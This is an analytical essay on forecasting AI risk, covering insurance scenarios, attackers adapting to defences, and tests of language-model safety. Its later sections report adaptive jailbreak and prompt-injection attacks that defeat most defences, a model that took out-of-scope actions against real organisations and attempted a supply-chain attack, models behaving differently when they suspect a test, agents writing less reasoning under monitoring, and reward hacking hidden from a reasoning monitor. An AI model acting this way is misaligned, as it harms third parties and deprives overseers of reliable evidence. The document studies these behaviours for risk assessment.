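Carpenter and colleagues' remedy extends an exercise the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. In 2024 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in central Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. It specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. Carpenter and colleagues would have underwriters estimate a scenario's probability as well. An agency would write a scenario, underwriters would estimate its rate and cost while also watching real events, and the agency would combine the results, publish them and write another scenario.

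In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. They don't put a number on it, so suppose underwriters expect such an attack once in 500 years, at a cost of $50 billion. That adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios systematically and notices an imaginable risk only with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate is too low by

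(1 − π) × rate × cost

If π is 0.3, the analyst misses $70 million a year.

The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth, so it doesn't show that writing scenarios makes estimates more accurate. If the underwriters' rate were ten times too high, the formula would still count the difference as the analyst's error. Carpenter and colleagues consider exaggerated fears, and want one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate them, so that underwriters can give a frightening story a low probability. This seems sensible, but there may be no attacks to check their estimates against.

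Suppose the government acts on the subway scenario by monitoring requests to AI models and guarding laboratories, and the rate falls to once in 1,000 years. The estimated loss falls by $50 million a year. If half of the deterred attackers switch to an equally damaging attack that nobody has imagined, the true expected loss falls by only $25 million a year. The estimate overstates the saving because it leaves out attacks nobody has imagined.

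In the model, imagining a catastrophe moves it from unknown to known without changing the other unknown risks. That is reasonable for accidents, but attackers who read the published scenarios may avoid them, as in Brown and Cox's example of a published ranking. Carpenter and colleagues concede that malicious people could learn from the process, and that a misaligned AI system might prefer harms humans have not imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would make it harder for underwriters to share information and compare estimates.

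They also defend a "memoryless" rate, where the chance of an attack tomorrow doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. They argue that a scheming AI would avoid revealing when it was likely to act. But an attacker with unpredictable timing can still respond to the defence, like those who never struck Cox's depot on guarded days. And if an AI system waits until the stakes are high, years of good behaviour will produce a low estimate just before it acts.

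### The 2026 debate over Claude Mythos and AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and gave selected companies early access so they could fix their products. Cyber insurers had been cutting prices, and actuaries had to decide whether their claim rates were out of date.

In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Weiss reports divided opinion about the AI model Mythos. Some security experts said people could already find many of the same flaws by combining existing models skilfully. Mythos's ability to exploit them was more clearly new. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The institute couldn't say whether Mythos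 would succeed against a well-defended network. Weiss suggests that actuaries reconsider claim frequencies, particularly for failures at cloud providers that many policyholders share.

Finding more flaws raises claims only if criminals exploit them before companies install the fixes. How much claims change therefore depends on how quickly attackers use the new tools compared with defenders, and claims from before April are little help in predicting that.

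One response is to widen the range of possible losses without predicting whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the company's own model, which is set to give claims a 25% chance of exceeding an insurer's plan by 10 points of premium in a year, a 10% chance of exceeding it by 20 points and a low single-digit chance of exceeding it by 30. For an insurer that expects claims to equal 50% of premiums, this means a 10% chance that they reach 70%. Claims rose by about 22 points of premium in 2020, which fits those odds, but one bad year in a young market can't confirm them. The model also has a setting for periods when attacks become easier, and someone has to decide when to use it.

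Insurance for AI agents has even less history. Trout and colleagues say most of the risk currently falls under "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention AI agents nor exclude them, so insurers carry the risk without charging for it. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions, which protects them but leaves the companies that use agents exposed.

Trout and colleagues also argue that past claims data will quickly lose its value. They report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, claims from two years ago involve agents that could handle tasks only 1/64 as long. They propose using test scores in place of claims data, and repeating the tests and monitoring the agent while the policy runs. Test scores are more current than claims, but an insurer can use them to set premiums only if the agent behaves in use as it did in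 the test.

How reliable old data are probably depends on the kind of claim. A chatbot that invents a refund policy isn't deliberately exploiting a gap in cover, so re-estimating the risk frequently may be enough. Criminals who learn to manipulate one widely used model could produce many claims at once. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues recommend government backstops and an insurer owned by the AI developers. They think policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but the lead author's employer has a commercial interest in that forecast.

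### Insurance as regulation

Insurance premiums may do some good even if insurers can't price AI risk accurately. Trout thinks insurers can more easily correct how much of an activity a company does than how carefully the company does it. A premium that rises with the number of AI agents in use makes each extra agent more expensive, even if the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones.

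Suppose each use of an AI system causes expected harm of $2 million to other people, but the company would go bankrupt before paying in full and so bears only $0.5 million. It goes ahead with any use worth more than $0.5 million to it. If it must buy full insurance at $1.5 million per use, it drops the uses worth between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, all of which do more harm than good. A premium of $3 million would also stop uses worth between $2 million and $3 million, which do more good than harm. If the values of possible uses are spread evenly, any premium between $0.5 million and $3.5 million is still better than no insurance requirement, because it is closer to the true harm than the $0.5 million the company bears now.

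That leaves a lot of room for error, but the company would have no reason to buy insurance at $1.5 million when going without costs it $0.5 million. This is one reason to make insurance compulsory, as Trout proposes for catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. A flat price also gives a fully insured company no reward for taking care. And the example assumes that the harm per use stays the same as the number of uses falls. If a fixed number of criminals cause the harm and will attack whichever systems remain, cutting the number of uses by a fifth may not prevent any attacks.

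For insurance to make customers more careful as well, the insurer has to inspect them and charge the careless ones more. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Studies of pollution insurance reviewed by Trout suggest that insurers reduce harm mainly where losses are large and rare. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage.

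Trout therefore prefers one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers it covers. With no competitors, it would keep more of the benefit of its safety research. But if courts held developers liable only for falling below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer could save money by keeping that standard low. Trout favours making developers liable for harm whether or not they were careless, so that the insurer can save money only by reducing harm.

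## Cases in which attackers adapted to known defences

In January 1973, after a series of hijackings, US airports began screening all passengers and their hand luggage. Major airports in other countries took most of that year to install metal detectors. This is one of the best-documented cases of attackers adapting to a defence, because screening began on a known date, everyone who entered an airport could see it, and researchers had counts of several kinds of attack from before and after.

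Hijackings fell almost at once after screening began. Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* reported that nobody had hijacked a US domestic airliner in the first five months. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, Landes (1977) used data up to 1972 to estimate that, without screening, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that occurred. Fixed parameters suit this purpose, since the aim is to estimate what would have happened if conditions had not changed. But Landes also held the chance of catching a hijacker at its 1972 level, so part of the difference may be due to better policing. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analysed the time between hijacking attempts and also found that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints.

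### What rose when hijackings fell

Landes counted only hijackings, but Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied several kinds of transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve people or institutions from more than one country. Using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988, they predicted each kind of attack from the recent history of all of them, then tested whether its level shifted when a new policy began. After the metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building all rose.

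Other kinds of hostage-taking rose within three years. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) consider a switch from hijacking to kidnapping plausible because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity. In their model, a terrorist group divides its resources among kinds of attack until an extra dollar would achieve the same in each. Metal detectors make hijacking more expensive, so the group spends more on the alternatives.

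*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), is the main source of estimates of the switch from hijackings to other attacks. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, the review pooled five studies of airport security and found that screening was associated with 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined change was not statistically significant. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* also reports that Enders, who worked there, found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks such as kidnappings.

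These figures are less exact than they look. The 6.8 is an average over different outcomes, including assassinations and fatal attacks, and some of these overlap, so subtracting 6.25 from it does not give the net change in the number of attacks. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they partly re-examine the same events. The combined change may also be non-significant because the data are too noisy to show a real change. Lum and her co-authors found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, and they say only that there "may" be a substitution effect.

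The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, report an earlier estimate for attacks in which somebody died. Leaving out the terms for other events, it was

fatal attacks this quarter = 4.04 + 0.406 × (fatal attacks last quarter) + 5.62 × D

where D is 1 once airports have metal detectors and 0 before that. The detectors add 5.62 fatal attacks in the first quarter. Because each quarter's total also raises the next one's, the increase grows to 5.62/(1 − 0.406), or about 9.5 a quarter.

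That estimate of 5.62 used data up to mid-1996. When Enders and Sandler added the years to 1999, it fell to about 4.5 and was barely significant. It fell because fatal attacks had become rarer, although the new data contained no information about the 1970s. The series begins in 1970, so it has only twelve quarters without detectors. Fatal attacks peaked in 1976 and 1977, which Enders and Sandler attribute mainly to Palestinian groups operating outside Israel and left-wing groups in Europe. Those groups might have killed more people in those years with or without metal detectors. A model with no policy variables, which switches between quieter and more violent periods, fit the record slightly better.

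Enders and Sandler say a few more years of data would not remove the effect on hijackings, because it was so large and lasted so long. The fall in hijackings is therefore well established, the switch to other hostage-taking is likely, and the rise in fatal attacks is uncertain.

### Whether the switch did more harm

As with a vaccine against one biological agent, switching need not cancel the benefit of a defence. Let s be the share of prevented hijackings that attackers replace with something else, and let r be the harm from a replacement divided by the harm from a hijacking. Total harm falls if

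s × r < 1

If a replacement attack does 50% more harm than a hijacking, total harm still falls as long as attackers replace fewer than two thirds of the hijackings. If they replace all of them, total harm rises. The attacks that replaced hijackings after airports installed metal detectors may have been more harmful, since Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Terrorists had presumably preferred hijacking, the less deadly method, for its publicity or its ransoms, and the detectors removed that reason to choose it.

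The share s must have differed between hijackers. Many people hijacked American planes to get to Cuba, which they could not have done by kidnapping a diplomat. The terrorism data include these hijackings when the hijacker had a political purpose, such as asylum. If other attacks rose by as much as hijackings fell, either the organised groups more than replaced their own hijackings or something else caused part of the rise.

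The value of screening also depends on how often deterred hijackers switch to other kinds of attack. Landes estimated that the extra security cost $194 million over four years, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred. That may be worth paying to prevent an attack, but it is much harder to justify if the attackers turn to kidnapping instead.

Embassies are a less clear case. The United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Enders and Sandler's 1993 study found that sieges fell in the long run but assassinations rose, as attackers waited for diplomats to leave the protected grounds. Yet the study also linked the 1985 fortifications to about six fewer fatal attacks a quarter worldwide, and found no clear change in fatal attacks from the 1976 ones. It is hard to see how fortifying embassies could have increased assassinations and also reduced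 fatal attacks by that much. The drop more likely had other causes. Enders and Sandler acknowledge that their method cannot separate a policy's effects from those of other changes at about the same time.

Attackers also found ways past the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe hijackings between 1978 and 1981 in which people used, or pretended to have, weapons without metal. This adaptation took at least five years, whereas the first, a change of target, had taken less than three. Hijackings are nevertheless very rare today, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. Airports have changed their security many times since 1973, so the long decline is not evidence that the original detectors would still be enough.

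### Ransomware after backups

A firm with backups can restore files encrypted by ransomware without paying the attackers. In November 2019, a group called Maze published files stolen from Allied Universal, an American security company that had not paid the ransom. Other groups set up their own websites for leaked data during 2020. In this method, called double extortion, attackers encrypt a victim's files and also threaten to publish copies of them, and backups can't prevent the publication.

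The criminals could learn about backups by negotiating with victims, without inspecting anyone's defences, because a firm that can restore its files has less reason to pay. Maze's change of method was strategic, but selection probably also helped it spread, since other groups could copy whatever seemed to bring in money.

People usually explain double extortion as a response to better backups. This fits the criminals' incentives, but it is less well established than the fall in hijackings. Stolen data also puts pressure on firms without backups, especially where the law penalises leaks of personal information, so groups had a reason to steal data even if backups had not improved. Insurers' demands for backups are unlikely to have started the change, because they mostly came after the heavy losses of 2020. A good test would need records showing which victims had working backups before 2019,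 and whether the groups that most often attacked such victims were the first to steal data.

Suppose 60% of ransomware victims without backups pay, but only 10% of those with backups do. A forecaster who assumes these rates are fixed would expect payments to fall by five sixths if every firm went from having no backups to having them. If attackers then threaten to publish stolen data and 30% of victims pay, payments still fall, but only by half.

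Backups also reduce costs other than the ransom. In SaferAI's baseline for small firms, recovery costs about four times as much as the average ransom payment, an average that includes firms that pay nothing. A backup that shortens recovery by a third would therefore save more than one that eliminated ransom payments. Counting only ransom payments would exaggerate the share of backups' benefit that double extortion removed.

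### Image classifiers

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning can test different attacks against the same defence, which terrorism researchers cannot do. Much of the early work on these attacks concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for most people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Many researchers published defences and reported that these stopped known attacks.

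In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly before the conference met. Most attacks at the time used the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error changes as each pixel changes. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless or hard to calculate, so the standard attacks failed, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. The three researchers found them by approximating the gradient or avoiding the part of the defence that hid it.

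By 2020, researchers knew they should test a defence with attacks designed for it. That year, a group led by Florian Tramèr re-tested thirteen defences and got around all of them, even though most of the developers had tried to run such tests. The advice was not enough, because developers often failed to find the attack that would break their own defence.

In these studies, the success rate clearly changed because the attackers adapted, since the classifier and the defence stayed the same. The attackers knew everything about the defence, including its code. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that training brought meaningful robustness when developers generated new attacks against the current classifier throughout training, rather than using a fixed collection. Even then, the classifier was robust only to the kinds of attack used in training.

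### Defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the same weakness when they re-tested twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in an email or other document that the model will read. The designers of most of the twelve had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program with a small budget.

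For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, then repeatedly tried attacks, scored the results and revised the attacks. The success rate is the share of test cases in which they found an attack that worked.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions tell the model what to trust or refuse | Above 95% for all three |
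| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks | Above 90% for three and 71% for one |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check looks for signs that the model has been misled | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every test |

The results differed most where the old and new tests used the same benchmark. Two of the prompting defences let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed list of attacks, and one of the trained models let through 2%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three. These percentages are for models available in 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model might do better or worse behind the same defences.

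The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences. Participants succeeded in every scenario, including some where they had little information about the system. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

The 100% is the success rate of a whole group of attackers, and it is a poor guide to how often a single criminal with a few hours would succeed. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.3%. The group's rate is the relevant figure for a company whose product is open to the public, particularly if the first person to succeed tells everyone else.

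### Secret and published defences

One of the twelve defences, called MELON, runs the model twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one that an attacker is not supposed to know about. If the model takes the same actions, the instructions probably came from a document rather than the user. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time when they used a full description of it.

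MELON therefore stopped 24% of attacks while its design was secret and 5% once the attacker knew it. Most of its protection against this attacker came from secrecy. Testing a secret defence only with uninformed attackers measures the defence and the secrecy together, and the secrecy can be lost in a day if an employee leaks the design or someone publishes the code. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence, following a long-standing rule in computer security that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows its design.

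That rule gives a worst case, and a bank may still gain from keeping its review limit secret because thieves have to spend money and risk arrest to discover it. The bank gains less if they can experiment with little expense or risk. The 76% figure shows that an attacker who can make many attempts may get around a hidden check without knowing it exists.

A secret defence also can't deter attackers who don't know about it, so it has to work when they attack. By contrast, hijackers stayed away from airports partly because they could see the checkpoints.

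### A tester's task and a criminal's choice

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. When they attacked filters, their automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a criminal would not normally see. The attacker in their tests also could not give up and switch to another target.

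A criminal can choose another target, as the terrorists of the 1970s did. A defence that takes a week to break may therefore be enough to protect a company if a neighbouring company has equally valuable data and no defence, though it won't necessarily reduce crime overall. Such a defence works less well when one successful attack can be reused many times. If it costs $200 to find wording that works against a model used by 10,000 companies, the search costs two cents per company.

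The re-tests therefore show what a determined attacker can do, but not how many attackers are determined. Suppose 90% of attackers copy old attacks and succeed 2% of the time, while the other 10% adapt and succeed 96% of the time. The overall success rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 11.4%

That is almost six times the rate in the fixed test, and adaptive attackers account for 84% of the successes. If only 1% of attackers adapt, the overall rate is about 2.9%, fairly close to the rate in the fixed test. A company needs to estimate the share of attackers who adapt before it can use either success rate in a loss forecast. That share may rise if the defence blocks the easy attacks, because the people who relied on them then have to adapt or give up.

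Nasr and colleagues say filters are still useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but they found that stacking several filters did not stop their adaptive attacks. A company therefore can't estimate its risk by multiplying the filters' failure rates together. Two filters that each miss 10% of known attacks would together let through 1% if their mistakes were independent, but an attacker looks for wording that gets past both.

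### Hacking agents that improve after the test

An attacker can also make a safety assessment out of date by improving the AI system after the test. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured this with an agent that solves hacking puzzles from the InterCode CTF benchmark. They gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent on several. Without help from a stronger model or other outside source, the attacker could improve the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to its starting point. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, puts the cost at about $36.

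A relative gain of 40% would take an agent from solving 50% of the puzzles to solving 70%. Wei and colleagues considered simple measures, such as letting the agent retry or work longer, revising its instructions after failures, and retraining it on its own successes. Revising the instructions showed the most potential. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the agent either gets into a system or doesn't, so the attacker can easily tell which changes helped.

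The agent improved under controlled conditions, but the experiment does not show that criminals improve agents this way. It also does not show how much more damage they would cause, since puzzles are simpler than defended company networks. However, the cost is unlikely to stop them. SaferAI's ransomware model depends on benchmark results, so testing an unimproved agent could make the forecast too low even if the experts judged everything else correctly.

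The benefit of trying again depends on how a failed attempt affects later ones. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, five attempts give it a 67% chance of at least one success. On a real network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the security staff, which makes the next attempt harder. Wei and colleagues therefore assessed the two situations separately and found that the risk differed considerably between them.

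Wei and colleagues propose reporting how an agent's performance rises with the attacker's computing budget, instead of a single score. An assessor can then compare the cost of each improvement with what a criminal could expect to earn from it. The curve needs updating because computing gets cheaper and attackers may find better methods than the ones the researchers tried.

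## AI systems that respond to being measured

A safety test result becomes outdated if an attacker later improves the AI agent. It can also be wrong from the start if the agent behaves better during the test than it does otherwise.

### What clean tests can show

Engineers test a system on a sample of situations to estimate how often it will misbehave across all the situations in which people will use it. If it misbehaves at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

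(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. So 3,000 clean tests put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided tests and real uses are exchangeable.

Engineers can easily overestimate how many of their tests are independent. If they run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the system does the same thing every time in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%.

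Now take a hypothetical model that recognises 96% of tests and hides its misbehaviour in those. Only the other 120 of the 3,000 tests can reveal anything, so the bound rises to 3/120, or 2.5%. If h is the share of tests in which the model would hide misbehaviour, then

bound ≈ 3/[n(1 − h)]

The engineers need to know h, the share of tests the model recognises, but not which 120 tests it failed to recognise. With h at 96%, they would need 75,000 clean tests to get the bound back to 0.1%. With h at 99%, the original 3,000 tests give a bound of about 10%, and with h at 100% no number of tests gives any bound. The engineers can't work out h from the clean record.

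The calculation assumes that the model never holds back in real use. If it also holds back in 90% of real uses because it mistakes them for tests, it acts freely in 10% of real uses and 4% of tests. It then misbehaves 2.5 times as often in use as in tests, and the bound is 0.25%. If it suspected a test equally often in both settings, the original bound of 0.1% would still hold. The error comes from the difference between tests and use, so an engineer would have to measure how often the model suspects a test in both.

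The 3/n bound is also crude, because it uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more from a small sample by estimating the probability, however small, that the model gives a harmful answer to each query. It then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries. Suppose L, the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability, is 20 among 100 queries and 14 among 1,000, a fall of 30%. If L falls another 30% with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 4.8 among a million. The worst query would then produce a harmful answer about once in 120 tries, compared with once in 1.2 million for the worst of the first 1,000.

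The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. The method assumes that the extreme cases keep following the same curve and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Under those assumptions, it can predict failures too rare to appear in a test. But a model that answers differently when it recognises a test query would shift the whole curve, and forecasts extrapolated from that curve would be wrong too.

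### How often models suspect a test

The 96% in the hypothetical example is a real figure, but it measures something else. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or whether it then behaved differently. It also covers only one test, and there is no matching figure for ordinary use.

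Anthropic has measured more directly whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a second model scored how much each state had affected the model's actions. The second model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this awareness from invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A fully aware model can also be fully invariant, in which case its awareness doesn't make the test results less reliable. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

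When a situation appears to be a test, an AI model may act more carefully because its behaviour appears to be scored, or less carefully because its actions appear to have no consequences. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network and gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install.

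In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such conduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning treats everything as a simulation.

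That recommendation seems right. If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had been the whole cause, tests would overstate the danger in ordinary use, but its own answers suggest that the belief was partly an excuse. The rate of 9 in 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%) is less useful because it is imprecise and describes only one task, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

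To measure the effect that cheema is interested in, researchers could take a set of scenarios, remove the signs of a test from a random half, and compare how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaved in 30 of 1,000 runs without the signs and 10 of 1,000 with them, the difference would be about three times its standard error. Comparing the 96% of runs in which a model considered whether it was being tested with the other 4% would not isolate the effect, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. Even the randomized experiment would remove only the signs that the researchers know about.

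There is some direct evidence that AI systems respond to monitoring. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once OpenAI told them a monitor was watching. This fits the definition of a strategic AI, as does the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly expected a check. But writing less is not misbehaviour, and its main effect is that the next monitor has less to read.

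### A penalty on written reasoning

A measurement can also fail when the model has no beliefs about tests. In *reward hacking*, a model in training takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can catch shortcuts by reading it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

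Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with a penalty that could see the model's reasoning. The run contributed to no released model. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level, so the penalty very probably caused their decline in the first run.

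Suppose, to put these figures together, that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that go with them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An engineer who counted hacking terms would report a large improvement. A more careful engineer would count the shortcuts that the model mentioned and divide by 88.8%, the share it originally mentioned. That gives 90 shortcuts at the end, a fall of 10%, when the true number had risen by 26%. The estimate is wrong because it assumes this share stayed constant, but training had cut it to 63.6%.

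This result comes from selection and doesn't require the model to act strategically, or even to know that the penalty existed. Training strengthens whatever scores well. A solution that took a shortcut and discussed it lost points, while one that took the same shortcut silently kept them, so silent shortcuts became more common, just as junk mail gets through when a filter misses its wording. The episode is also a case of performative prediction, since using the measure changed the data. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy keeps the measure useful for longer, but it also leaves shortcuts unpunished where the reasoning is the only evidence of them.

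### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers now combine test results with other evidence in long written arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anybody noticing). It also claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. It supports this second claim with four arguments, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones.

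Those two arguments share a weakness. Experience with earlier models helps only if the new ones resemble them, and both earlier and current assessments would show no problems if models behaved well whenever they recognised an assessment. Because both arguments can fail for the same reason, together they provide weaker evidence than two independent arguments would. Anthropic itself warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would violate stationarity, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes, which would violate exchangeability.

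Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

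The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. They agreed that the risk was low because of what models couldn't yet do, so it has to be re-estimated for every new model. A low risk that depended on good safeguards might last longer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

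### EleutherAI's model of AI labour

If AI systems do much of the work of building and monitoring their successors, a hidden fault in one generation can affect how well anyone can measure the next. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a population-level model of this process. It divides the AI labour used to build AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that sufficiently mature later audits would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to produce more such work in successor systems. Cooperative labour is work that those audits would approve and that tends to make successor systems cooperative too. A single AI system can contribute to both pools.

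Let q be the uncooperative share. Its rate of change is

q′ = γ(Fᵤ/F − q)

where Fᵤ/F is the fraction of new production that the uncooperative pool captures, and γ is the rate at which new systems replace old ones. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour and not in years, and sets γ at 1.75. Suppose uncooperative labour is 5% of the total but captures 10% of new production. Its share then rises by about 0.09 percentage points each time total AI labour grows by 1%.

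The uncooperative pool gains in two ways. It reproduces itself, and cooperative developers produce uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers can intercept only the misbehaviour that they observe and then fix. The observed fraction is

O = m/(m + e)

where m is the accumulated stock of monitors, filters and corrections that cover known kinds of misbehaviour, and e is the stock of ways to misbehave that they don't cover. The second stock grows as AI does more kinds of work, and also because uncooperative labour works to evade detection.

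This fraction can hide a trend. If m equals e, developers see half of all misbehaviour, so a true share of 10% looks like 5%. If e then doubles while m stays the same, they see a third, and a true share of 15% still looks like 5%. In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, though by less. Even so, for every path that ends well, there is one that ends badly and looks almost the same from outside.

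A simplified version shows what determines the outcome. Leave out human labour, let both pools reproduce equally well, let every correction turn uncooperative work into cooperative work, and hold the fixed fraction constant at f. If k is the leakage rate, the uncooperative share settles at

q = k(1 − f)/(k + f − kf)

With invented values of 5% for leakage and 20% for the fixed fraction, the uncooperative share settles at 17%. Halving leakage alone lowers it to 9%, and doubling the fixed fraction alone lowers it to 7%. If developers fix nothing, the share rises to 100% however small the leakage, because nothing leaves the uncooperative pool.

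EleutherAI's full model starts with a 5% uncooperative share, which settles at about 25% under the central estimates. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk. Under the central estimates, if AI labour keeps growing at the assumed pace, the share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after AI labour first equals human labour and takes more than five years to pass 20%. Under slightly worse assumptions, the uncooperative pool takes over completely. The share stays just under 10% if leakage is halved, if uncooperative systems propagate about 30% less effectively, or if detection and repair work three to six times better.

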